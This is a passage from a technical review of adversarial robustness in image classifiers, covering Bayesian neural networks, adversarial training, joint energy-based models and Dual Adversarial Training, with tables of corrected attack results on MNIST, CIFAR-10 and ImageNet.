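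In practice, weight decay does not shrink all weights equally, because shrinking those that help separate the classes raises the training loss. Weight decay can therefore change the direction of w as well as its length. However, the Gaussian prior penalises Euclidean length, which is a poor predictor of the L1 norm. A classifier that uses one pixel value with a weight of 1 has the same Euclidean length as one that uses all 3,072 values with weights of 0.018. The two are equally plausible under the prior, but an attack at 8/255 shifts the first score by 0.03 and the second by 1.74.

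A Laplace prior, whose negative logarithm is proportional to the L1 norm, would match this attack better, but it still ignores the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues showed what adversarial training does in the linear case. If m is the score, with its sign chosen so that a positive value means a correct label, adversarial training minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

The L1 norm now appears inside the loss, next to the margin m. Once m is well above ε‖w‖₁, the penalty almost vanishes, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights however large the margin is. Arce and colleagues argue more generally that robustness is a local property around the training examples, so a prior fixed before seeing the data cannot express it. They treat methods such as TRADES as adding a data-dependent term to the posterior. TRADES penalises differences between the label probabilities of a clean image and its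 attacked copy.

The width of the prior still has some effect. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Blaas and Roberts (2021) on a three-layer Bayesian network. Narrow priors gave the network a small Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input) and made it more robust, but it could no longer fit the data. Wide priors had the opposite effect.

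### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network labels a picture by averaging over n sets of weights drawn from the posterior:

p(y|x, D) ≈ [p(y|x, θ_1) + … + p(y|x, θ_n)] / n

The hope, as in the idealised networks of Gal and Smith, is that the sampled networks agree on familiar pictures and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In practice nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so everything depends on an approximation. Four are common in robustness tests:

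- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior, but in practice it works only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.
- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to minimise the sum of average loss and KL divergence given above.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at test time and treats each resulting network as a sample.
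- Function-space variational inference measures the distance from the prior between functions and not between weights.

In 2020, a theoretical result seemed to explain why averaging should also protect against attacks. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, considered networks of unlimited width, trained to convergence on unlimited data that lie on a smooth surface in pixel space. Their argument has four steps:

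1. Every such network has zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface does not change the loss, so any remaining gradient must point straight off it.
2. The data say nothing about what happens off the surface. For any network whose gradient there is v, another network has the same outputs on the surface and the gradient −v.
3. The two networks fit the data equally well. If the prior over weights is uniform, they are therefore equally probable under the posterior.
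4. When the Bayesian network averages over the posterior, v and −v cancel. An attacker who follows the average gradient has no direction to follow.

The last step requires all the weights that produce v to be, together, exactly as probable as all the weights that produce −v, so finding pairs of networks is not enough. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the 2020 paper only conjectured this. They prove it for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weight priors if the data lie on a linear subspace (a flat surface through the origin).

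An infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average output at x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and each training point. For fully connected networks, these similarities depend on x only through its dot products with itself and with the training points. A direction at right angles to the subspace containing x and the training points has a dot product of zero with all of them, so a small step in that direction leaves the average output unchanged to first order.

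Photographs probably do not lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately on curved surfaces, because nearby training points tend to dominate the prediction, but they have not proved it. The theorem also covers only the gradient at points on the surface. Projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point near the original picture, where the average gradient may not be zero. A function whose gradient is zero at one point can also change a lot a short distance away.

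Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They trained a network of about 1.8 million weights with HMC and one of almost a million with variational inference, and both reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST. Across 1,000 test images, the components of the average gradient shrank towards zero as the number of sampled networks rose to 100. Attacks using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent changed the label probabilities no more than, and sometimes less than, a random attack that moved each pixel value up or down by ε.

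They took this as support for the theorem, but a broken attack could also explain it, because a working search should do at least as well as random changes within the same limit.

### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

Feng and colleagues re-examined the published code behind this and other claims of robustness, and found that the attacks had been weaker than they appeared. All of the code contained the same error, which was to apply softmax twice. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax to them, but a Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, the second softmax reduces even a probability of 1 to 0.23, which weakens the gradient the attack relies on.

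The code for the vanishing-gradient experiments had two further problems. It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks when it should have attacked the loss of their average prediction. The networks also had such large logits that rounding errors reduced many gradients to exactly zero. Feng and colleagues rescaled the logits by a factor of 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. The same scaling that does nothing for robustness in the linear example can thus hide an attack's gradient. After the corrections, accuracy on attacked MNIST digits looked very different:

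| Network and attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

A second group proposed an extra training penalty for Bayesian neural networks. The group's code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and its step size was far larger than the whole perturbation limit. Correcting both errors lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent from 11.4% to 4.2% at a perturbation limit of 0.16.

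A third claim came from Smith and Gal (2018), in a separate paper from their work on idealised networks. They reported that a dropout network's uncertainty could help detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. But their code left the normalisation layers in training mode, so the network's output for each image depended on the other images in its batch. The code also clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 1 when making noisy comparison images, although the values ran from 0 to 255. With these errors and the double softmax corrected, detection was no better than chance.

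Feng and colleagues then ran their own test, training networks with all four approximations and giving the attacker full knowledge of the weights. They attacked the labels with the one-step fast gradient sign method and with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, using 10 sampled networks per step. The final prediction averaged 100 samples. The perturbation limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had four convolutional layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer design.

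| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, one-step attack | MNIST, 40-step attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one-step attack | CIFAR-10, 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | not run | not run | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
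| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under the stronger attack, the Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary network. The function-space method looked best under the one-step attack, which shows that a weak test can be misleading. Gal and Smith found their HMC network more resistant, but they had tested it only on synthetic digits and with smaller perturbations.

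A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were more uncertain about attacked images than clean ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejecting the most uncertain ones first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Their strongest attack first fooled the classifier and then lowered its uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods scored about 20% against it, so they mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Even an attack aimed only at the label reduced the scores to 20–23%.

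HMC did better on MNIST, scoring 60% under the strongest attack, but its score fell to 41% on Fashion MNIST. A closer approximation to the posterior may therefore preserve some warning signal. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave.

Out-of-distribution inputs were just as easy to disguise. In another test, half the pictures were from CIFAR-10 and half were house numbers. Without an attack, the three Bayesian methods scored between 77.5% and 80.5%. When an attack made small changes to the house numbers alone, all three scored about 15%, and the networks gave the house numbers higher confidence than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

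Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of the vanishing-gradient theory, but not the theory itself. Bortolussi and colleagues still report that Bayesian networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, including attacks that use no gradients. Such attacks are a useful check because vanishing gradients cannot make them fail. But a network that withstands a weaker attack is still vulnerable if a stronger one succeeds.

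### Combining a weight prior with adversarial training

Two years before the vanishing-gradient paper, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, had already found that a Bayesian network had no defensive value by itself. Their proposal was to train one on attacked pictures. Adv-BNN gives each weight a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Each training step has two parts:

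1. Projected gradient descent searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, drawing new weights at every step.
2. The training procedure then adjusts the means and standard deviations to lower the loss on the attacked picture, plus the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior.

They found that the KL term could be too strong for small datasets or large networks, so they multiplied it by a factor α between 0 and 1. This amounts to setting β = 1/α in the Gibbs posterior, which gives the data more influence than ordinary Bayesian inference would.

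On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.035 (about 9/255), Adv-BNN scored 45.4% and ordinary adversarial training scored 31.1%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost equal, at 79.7% and 80.3%.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, suspected a flaw in the original attack, which used the gradient of only one randomly drawn network per step. Such a gradient can point in an unrepresentative direction. Zimmermann averaged the gradient over many draws and repeated the test on STL-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The ordinary network in this comparison also had better-tuned adversarial training.

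| Training | Clean | Limit 0.035, original attack | Limit 0.035, averaged attack | Limit 0.07, original attack | Limit 0.07, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | not applicable | 10.8% | not applicable |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adv-BNN's advantage disappeared. Training it on the stronger attack gave it a small lead, but Zimmermann thought this might come only from the choice of settings. Problems in the published code prevented a retest on CIFAR-10, so the larger gap reported there remains unchecked. The averaged attack, which averages the gradients of the separate networks, may not be the strongest available. Feng and colleagues argue that attacking the loss of the averaged prediction works better.

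They also object to calling Adv-BNN Bayesian. Its training replaces the observed images with attacked versions that change as the weights change, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data.

### A prior on the attacker

Arce and colleagues answer that objection by making the attack part of the probability model. Their stochastic adversarial channel, p(x′|x, θ), is a distribution over the altered pictures x′ that an attacker might produce from a clean picture x. It can include several kinds of attack, some random noise, and some chance of no attack at all. The posterior for training is then

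p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) × product over examples of [average of p(y|x′, θ) over x′]

Averaging the logarithm of p(y|x′, θ) instead makes the computation easier. The best solution to this simpler problem is a Gibbs posterior with β = 1, whose energy is the training loss averaged over possible attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training is a limiting case in which the channel always produces the worst perturbation within the limit, the prior is flat, and training keeps only the most probable weights. In 2025, Sabanayagam and colleagues proposed a robust Gibbs posterior, which keeps the worst-case channel but retains the whole posterior over weights.

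Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018) alternates between drawing weights with probability proportional to exp(−loss) times the prior and drawing attacked data with probability proportional to exp(+loss − cost), where the cost measures the size of the change. Arce and colleagues use the framework to prove that no single joint distribution has both as its conditionals, so the procedure does not sample from a valid posterior.

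They compared several versions of their method on MNIST, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent and an L2 limit of 2:

| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network without a defence | 96% | 6% |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Half clean images, half one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of noise and three kinds of attack | 97% | 70% |
| Inferring the clean image at test time | 89% | 81% |

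The last method is applied after training. It uses the channel in reverse, weighting each training image by how likely an attacker was to turn it into the observed image. This takes over a thousand times as long per image as a normal prediction.

On MNIST, randomness in the training attacks made a large difference. Multi-step adversarial training did no better than the one-step version, at 15%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the mixture kept 53% accuracy under attack and adversarial training only 5%. This evidence is weaker than the MNIST evidence because the adversarially trained network had failed to learn properly and was only 41% accurate on clean images.

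The network without a defence also kept 32%, which is suspiciously high. An L2 limit of 2 allows every change that a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows, since those changes have an L2 length of at most 1.74. Feng and colleagues reduced similar Bayesian networks to about 5% using only changes within the per-pixel limit. Unless the two groups scaled pixel values differently, the attack on the CIFAR-10 networks was too weak to show how robust they are.

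### Priors on functions and outputs

Priors over functions avoid the question of what a plausible weight looks like. A designer chooses some inputs x̃ and the label probabilities that the network should give there, then adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) + λ · average over x̃ of KL(desired probabilities ‖ p(y|x̃, θ))

If the network should give all ten classes equal probability on unfamiliar pictures, the penalty is zero when it outputs 0.1 for each class. If it outputs 0.94 for "frog" and shares the rest equally, the penalty is 2.26 before multiplying by λ. Since exp(−penalty) multiplies the likelihood just as a prior does, the penalty expresses a preference among functions. Lin and colleagues build such a preference from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and treat the varying predictions of a stochastic network as samples from one.

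The hard part is choosing x̃, because no choice can cover all of pixel space and the network can still be overconfident wherever the penalty has no effect. For example, the network that Hein and colleagues trained with noise learned to be uncertain on noise but not on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Hafner, Tran and colleagues proposed noise contrastive priors in 2018. Their method creates the extra inputs by adding random noise to the training examples, and trains the network to give uncertain predictions on them, in the hope that the uncertainty will extend to inputs further from the training data. They dealt mainly with predicting numbers, where the desired output for these noisy inputs is a wide Gaussian. For a classifier, the equivalent is a nearly even spread of label probabilities.

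This is compatible with adversarial training, which requires the correct label on slightly altered pictures, only if the noise moves a picture well beyond the attack limit. In 3,072 dimensions, even a little noise does this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value moves a picture a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, roughly three times the greatest distance possible at an attack limit of 8/255.

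Prior Networks, introduced by Malinin and Gales in 2018, change what the network outputs. Instead of one set of label probabilities, the network produces a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets. Its parameters come from the logits:

α_k = exp(f_k), α_0 = α_1 + … + α_10

The average probability of class k is α_k/α_0, which equals the softmax output. The total α_0, which softmax discards, measures how tightly the distribution is concentrated around that average. A picture that could equally be a cat or a dog should produce a narrow distribution centred on an even split between the two. An unfamiliar picture should produce a flat distribution, under which almost any set of label probabilities is plausible.

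Two sets of logits near the start of the report put "frog" at 5 and −15, with the other classes five lower in each case. Softmax gives "frog" a probability of 0.94 in both cases, but α_0 is about 157 in the first and less than a millionth in the second.

Malinin and Gales trained the network to make this distinction by having it give narrow distributions on ordinary training pictures and flat ones on a separate set of out-of-distribution pictures. The result therefore depends on how well that set represents the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive later. The total α_0 also equals exp(−E(x)), where E(x) is the marginal energy of the classifier's logits, so a Prior Network controls this energy without fitting it to the distribution of the inputs.

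An attacker can also manipulate α_0. Untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers often lower E(x), which corresponds to a higher α_0 and makes the altered picture look more familiar. Kopetzki and colleagues (2021), cited by Feng and colleagues, attacked both the labels and the uncertainty of Dirichlet-based classifiers and prevented them from detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

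## How can a classifier learn the distribution of its inputs during training?

A Prior Network learns which inputs should have high energy from outside pictures that its designers supply. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) introduced the joint energy-based model (JEM), which instead fits E(x) to the training pictures, so that exp(−E(x)) should be proportional to the probability density of x under the training distribution. JEM needs no second network because the energy is computed from the classifier's existing logits.

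### The joint energy-based model

JEM treats the logit f_y as the negative energy of a picture and a label together:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(f_y) over every possible picture and all ten labels. Two results follow:

- Summing over the labels gives p(x) = [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_10)] / Z, so −log p(x) is the marginal energy E(x) defined earlier plus log Z.
- Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax.

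Adding the same number, c(x), to all ten logits lowers E(x) by c(x) and leaves the label probabilities unchanged. This number can differ from picture to picture. For example, a frog logit of 5 and nine logits of 0 give an energy of −5.1. Adding 3 to each logit leaves the frog probability at 0.94 and lowers the energy to −8.1, which makes the picture 20 times as likely relative to pictures whose logits have not changed.

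An ordinary ten-class classifier has ten outputs, but its predictions depend only on the nine independent differences between them. JEM training uses the remaining degree of freedom to represent p(x).

### Raising and lowering energies

JEM maximises the joint log-likelihood of the training pictures and their labels:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The label term is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed. The input term equals −E(x) − log Z, and nobody can compute Z for photographs. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights is easier to estimate:

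∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + average of ∇E(x′) over pictures x′ drawn from the model

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the training picture and raises the energy of pictures that are currently likely under the model. The two effects cancel on average once the model's distribution matches the data.

In the earlier example with three pictures, the plain frog had a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, the half-hidden frog 0.27 and the house number 0.005. Suppose the training data contain the two frogs equally often and no house numbers. The push on each energy is the model's probability minus the picture's share of the data, which is +0.23 for the plain frog, −0.23 for the half-hidden frog and +0.005 for the house number. The plain frog's energy rises even though it is in the training data, because its probability under the model was higher than its 0.5 share of the data.

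With more than three pictures, the average over the model has to come from samples. JEM draws them by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x − (α/2) ∇ₓE(x) + Gaussian noise with variance α

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The gradient moves the picture towards lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling in the nearest dip. If α shrinks on a suitable schedule and the process runs for long enough, the samples follow p(x).

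Grathwohl and colleagues did not have enough computing power to do this properly. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary training, so they took only 20 steps per iteration. They also set α to 2, which in theory requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. Noise that large would obscure the image when pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1, so they used 0.01. To make up for the short runs, they kept a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and started from one of those 95% of the time.

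These shortcuts bias the estimate of p(x), so the method keeps the label term separate and computes it exactly. Splitting the likelihood into p(x|y) and p(y) instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 30.1%.

Training was also unstable. Occasionally a sample from the buffer had a higher energy than random noise and a gradient orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and the model then diverged. Clipping the gradients or energies either failed to solve the problem or made the model worse, so Grathwohl and colleagues restarted from saved checkpoints, lowered the learning rate or doubled the number of sampling steps. They also noticed that new sampling chains nearly always produced frogs and old ones nearly always produced cars, which would not happen if the sampler had reached the model's distribution.

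### How robust was JEM?

JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design. Much of the gap comes from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that stabilises training. Removing it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%.

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked JEM on 300 test images, using projected gradient descent with 40 steps and 20 random restarts. They also attacked a version that refines each input with up to ten Langevin steps before classifying it, and the attack could differentiate through those steps. JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier, and refinement helped further, but adversarial training was still better over much of the range of perturbation sizes. Two attacks that use no gradients were less effective than projected gradient descent, which is some evidence that JEM's robustness was not merely due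 to gradient masking.

Later papers report weaker robustness for JEM. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it a robust accuracy of 40.5% at an L2 limit of 0.5, compared with 75.73% for adversarial training. At the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, which allows changes with an L2 norm up to three and a half times as large, Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of only 4.28% for JEM. Learning p(x) this way gives some protection against small changes but almost none against larger ones.

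The learned energy was not very good at detecting unfamiliar inputs either. Grathwohl and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 picture is rated more familiar than a random picture from another source. For house numbers, JEM's energy scored 0.67 and its label confidence 0.89, while an ordinary network's label confidence scored 0.93. For uniform noise, JEM's energy scored a perfect 1.0, but its label confidence scored 0.41, worse than chance.

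### Adversarial training as energy training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* that adversarial training already does part of what JEM does. They point out that an untargeted attack tends to lower E(x), as a Langevin step does. The attack also pushes the picture away from its correct label and keeps it within a small ball around the original, so they describe the attack as a biased way of sampling from the model.

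The weight update can be split in a similar way. Let x̂ be a sample from the model and ŷ a label drawn from the model's label probabilities for x̂. The gradient of the joint log-likelihood is the average of ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂). Adding and subtracting ∇f_y(x̂) divides it into two parts:

- The consistency part is ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_y(x̂), which compares the same label on the real picture and the sample.
- The contrastive part is ∇f_y(x̂) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂), which compares two labels on the sample. Its average over ŷ is ∇ log p(y|x̂).

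If x̂ is an attacked copy of x, the contrastive part is the same update that adversarial training makes. If x̂ is the real picture x, the consistency part is zero and the contrastive part becomes ordinary training. On this account, the three methods differ mainly in where their comparison pictures come from. Ordinary training takes them from the data, adversarial training from small balls around the data, and JEM from chains that start from noise.

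This helps to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable pictures. The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better. Yin and colleagues list an FID of 28.41 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 38.4 for JEM. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the robust classifier's samples started from photographs and JEM's from noise.

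But adversarial training drops the consistency part, which is the part that would determine the energy. Its loss depends only on label probabilities, so adding the same c(x) to every logit leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues link the consistency part to TRADES, but the TRADES penalty doesn't depend on c(x) either. That penalty also pulls the outputs for the clean and attacked pictures together, whereas the consistency part raises the correct logit on the real picture and lowers it on the sample. Adversarial training may well shape the energy in practice, but its loss doesn't make E(x) match the data.

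Mirza and colleagues measured this side effect. Across published CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%, the more robust ones tended to have smaller gaps between the energies of clean and attacked pictures. For most of a standard training run, the energies of clean and attacked training pictures stayed close. They then moved apart sharply, just as the error on attacked test pictures began to rise, a late loss of robustness known as robust overfitting. With TRADES, the gap stayed almost constant.

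These are correlations, but they suggested a training method. Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT) multiplies the TRADES loss for each training picture by

w(x) = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

Energies in these networks are mostly negative, so high-energy pictures are those with energies nearest zero. A picture with an energy of −1 gets a weight of 0.76, and one with an energy of −10 gets 0.10. Mirza and colleagues had found that low-energy pictures tend to be overfitted, and that leaving high-energy pictures out of adversarial training reduces robustness. They treat the weight as a constant when computing gradients, so the network can't reduce its loss just by shifting its energies.

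The gains were small. The table shows results for a version of WEAT that applies the classification loss to attacked images. All networks are ResNet-18s, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.43% | 45.37% | 54.78% | 20.99% |
| TRADES | 82.91% | 49.46% | 56.31% | 24.29% |
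| WEAT | 81.00% | 49.75% | 56.57% | 25.63% |

WEAT uses the energy to weight training images, but it doesn't train the energy to represent p(x). On CIFAR-10, its advantage over TRADES is 0.3 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs.

### Averaging over attacks

Adversarial training keeps only the worst perturbation that its search finds. ATENT, the method of Jagatap and colleagues, replaces that maximum with an average over many perturbed copies x′ of a training picture x, weighted by the Gibbs distribution

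p(x′|x) ∝ exp(β · loss(x′) − (γ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖²)

Capping the loss keeps the distribution well defined. The parameter γ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original picture. As γ grows without limit, only the original counts, and the method becomes ordinary training. β is an inverse temperature, and as it grows, the average concentrates on the copies with the highest loss.

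Suppose there are only three copies, with β = 1:

| Copy | Loss | Distance penalty | exp(loss − penalty) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Slightly changed | 2 | 0.5 | 4.48 | 0.54 |
| Changed more | 4 | 3 | 2.72 | 0.33 |

If all three lie within the attack limit, adversarial training uses the worst loss, 4, while ATENT uses the weighted average, 2.4. A real picture has too many possible copies to list, so ATENT samples them with Langevin steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, pulls the copy back towards x with a strength set by γ, and adds noise.

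ATENT reached 57.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent at 8/255, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training stopped early and 56.6% for TRADES. Its lead over early-stopped adversarial training is less than half a point under one attack, which is weak evidence that averaging works better than taking the maximum.

### Lowering confidence away from the data

None of the methods so far trains the classifier on unfamiliar pictures, where ReLU networks are prone to overconfidence. The theorem of Hein and colleagues has an awkward consequence for the energy as well. Once a scaled input tx has entered its final linear region, each logit has the form

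f_k(tx) = t · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. If the largest logit grows with t, E(tx) falls without limit, and inputs become ever more "likely" as they move away from the data. Over an unbounded input space Z would then be infinite. The limits on pixel values prevent that for pictures, but the classifier still needs some training away from the data if its outputs there are to mean anything.

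Hein and colleagues used noise for that training in the method described earlier, which they call adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). ACET searches for the worst noise nearby because covering the space outside the data with plain noise images would take a great many samples, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined this idea with adversarial training and used photographs in place of noise. Their method, RATIO, minimises

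average over training pictures of [worst loss for the correct label nearby] + λ · average over outside pictures of [worst loss for equal label probabilities nearby]

The loss for equal probabilities is the average of −log p(y|x′) over the ten labels. This equals the earlier penalty for departing from equal probabilities, plus a constant. The inner search looks for the small change that makes the classifier most confident about an outside picture, and the weight update then reduces that confidence. The number λ represents how often outside pictures will occur at test time relative to ordinary ones.

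Training on outside pictures also made the classifier more robust on ordinary ones. ACET alone, with no attacks on the CIFAR-10 pictures, gave 52.3% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5. Augustin and colleagues explain that the classifier learns not to let spurious features change its confidence, and that this carries over to ordinary pictures. Training on more pictures also reduces robust overfitting. But adding the outside term to adversarial training has a much smaller effect. Yin and colleagues report 76.25% for RATIO and 75.73% for adversarial training alone.

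RATIO controls only label probabilities, so its loss, like that of adversarial training, doesn't depend on c(x). It can give a classifier low confidence on a picture of a teapot without giving the picture high energy.

### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin and colleagues proposed Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) to train the energy directly without JEM's instability. DAT replaces the Langevin chains with a search that resembles an adversarial attack and starts from images outside the training data.

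The first stage is ordinary adversarial training, and an existing robust classifier can take its place. The second stage repeats four steps, given here with the settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a labelled training picture, search for the worst perturbation within an L2 limit of 0.5, and compute the classification loss on the result.
2. Take an outside picture and draw a label at random, such as "frog". Follow the gradient for up to 40 steps of length 0.1, each of which raises the frog logit. The search has no limit on total distance, and its end point is a contrastive sample, x_c.
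3. Take another training picture x and compute the binary cross-entropy loss −log σ(−E(x)) − log[1 − σ(−E(x_c))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This loss falls when the energy of x goes down or the energy of x_c goes up.
4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights.

Like JEM's gradient, the gradient of the loss in step 3 lowers the energy of data and raises the energy of samples, but it also includes factors that shrink as the energies move in those directions. JEM's gradient has no such factors. For a real picture, the factor is 1 − σ(−E(x)), which is 0.5 at E(x) = 0 and only 0.007 at E(x) = −5. A similar factor stops the energies of contrastive samples from rising without limit.

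Choosing a label in step 2 also helps, because training often diverged when the search used the marginal energy E(x) instead. The adversarial training in step 1 helps too. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training in a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gradients of the correct logits with respect to the pixels grew by orders of magnitude.

DAT trains in two stages because of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper, that the contrastive samples change throughout training, so the batch statistics drift and the same picture gets a different energy from one moment to the next. The loss then oscillates and fails to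 converge. Batch normalisation is still useful for learning the labels, so DAT keeps it in the first stage and freezes its statistics in the second.

### What DAT gives up

JEM aims for the full density p(x). DAT aims only for its support, the set of pictures that the data could produce at all. To see why, suppose the search in step 2 always finds the lowest energy available. If some real pictures had lower energies than others, contrastive samples would gather there, and the loss would raise those energies again. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, Yin and colleagues show that the optimum has these properties:

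- E(x) = 0 for every picture in the support.
- E(x) ≥ 0 for every other picture.
- The logits of a picture in the support are f_y = log p(y|x).

A common view of a frog and a very rare one then have the same energy, so the energy doesn't show which is more likely. The result also allows a picture outside the support to have an energy of exactly zero, so it doesn't guarantee that every unfamiliar picture will stand out. Real training stops the search after a fixed number of steps, which Yin and colleagues believe makes the search behave more like a sampler. DAT generates varied pictures, which supports their view but doesn't show that the energies follow the true density.

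Their published results for CIFAR-10 use AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| RATIO | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |
| DAT, up to 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| DAT, up to 50 steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |

The energy term greatly improves the generated pictures but does not improve robustness. A longer search makes the pictures better but lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy dropped from 72.16% under adversarial training to 65.76% and robust accuracy from 47.78% to 45.94%.

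On ImageNet, when both methods used a per-pixel limit of 4/255 in training and testing, DAT scored 57.94% and adversarial training 59.40%. The FID improved from 44.46 to 4.11. In another comparison, at an L2 limit of 3, DAT scored 56.40% and adversarial training 33.38%, but this gap may partly reflect a difference in training, because DAT had trained against L2 changes and the other network against per-pixel changes.

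A better energy might at least help detect unfamiliar pictures. Yin and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used clean pictures from outside the dataset and pictures that an attack had changed, by an L2 distance of up to 1, to look familiar. The scores are AUROCs.

| Classifier and score | House numbers | House numbers, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
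| JEM, label confidence | 0.893 | 0.073 | 0.876 | 0.192 |
| Adversarial training, label confidence | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.636 |
| RATIO, label confidence | 0.984 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.752 |
| DAT, label confidence | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.648 |
| DAT, energy | 0.801 | 0.605 | 0.848 | 0.665 |

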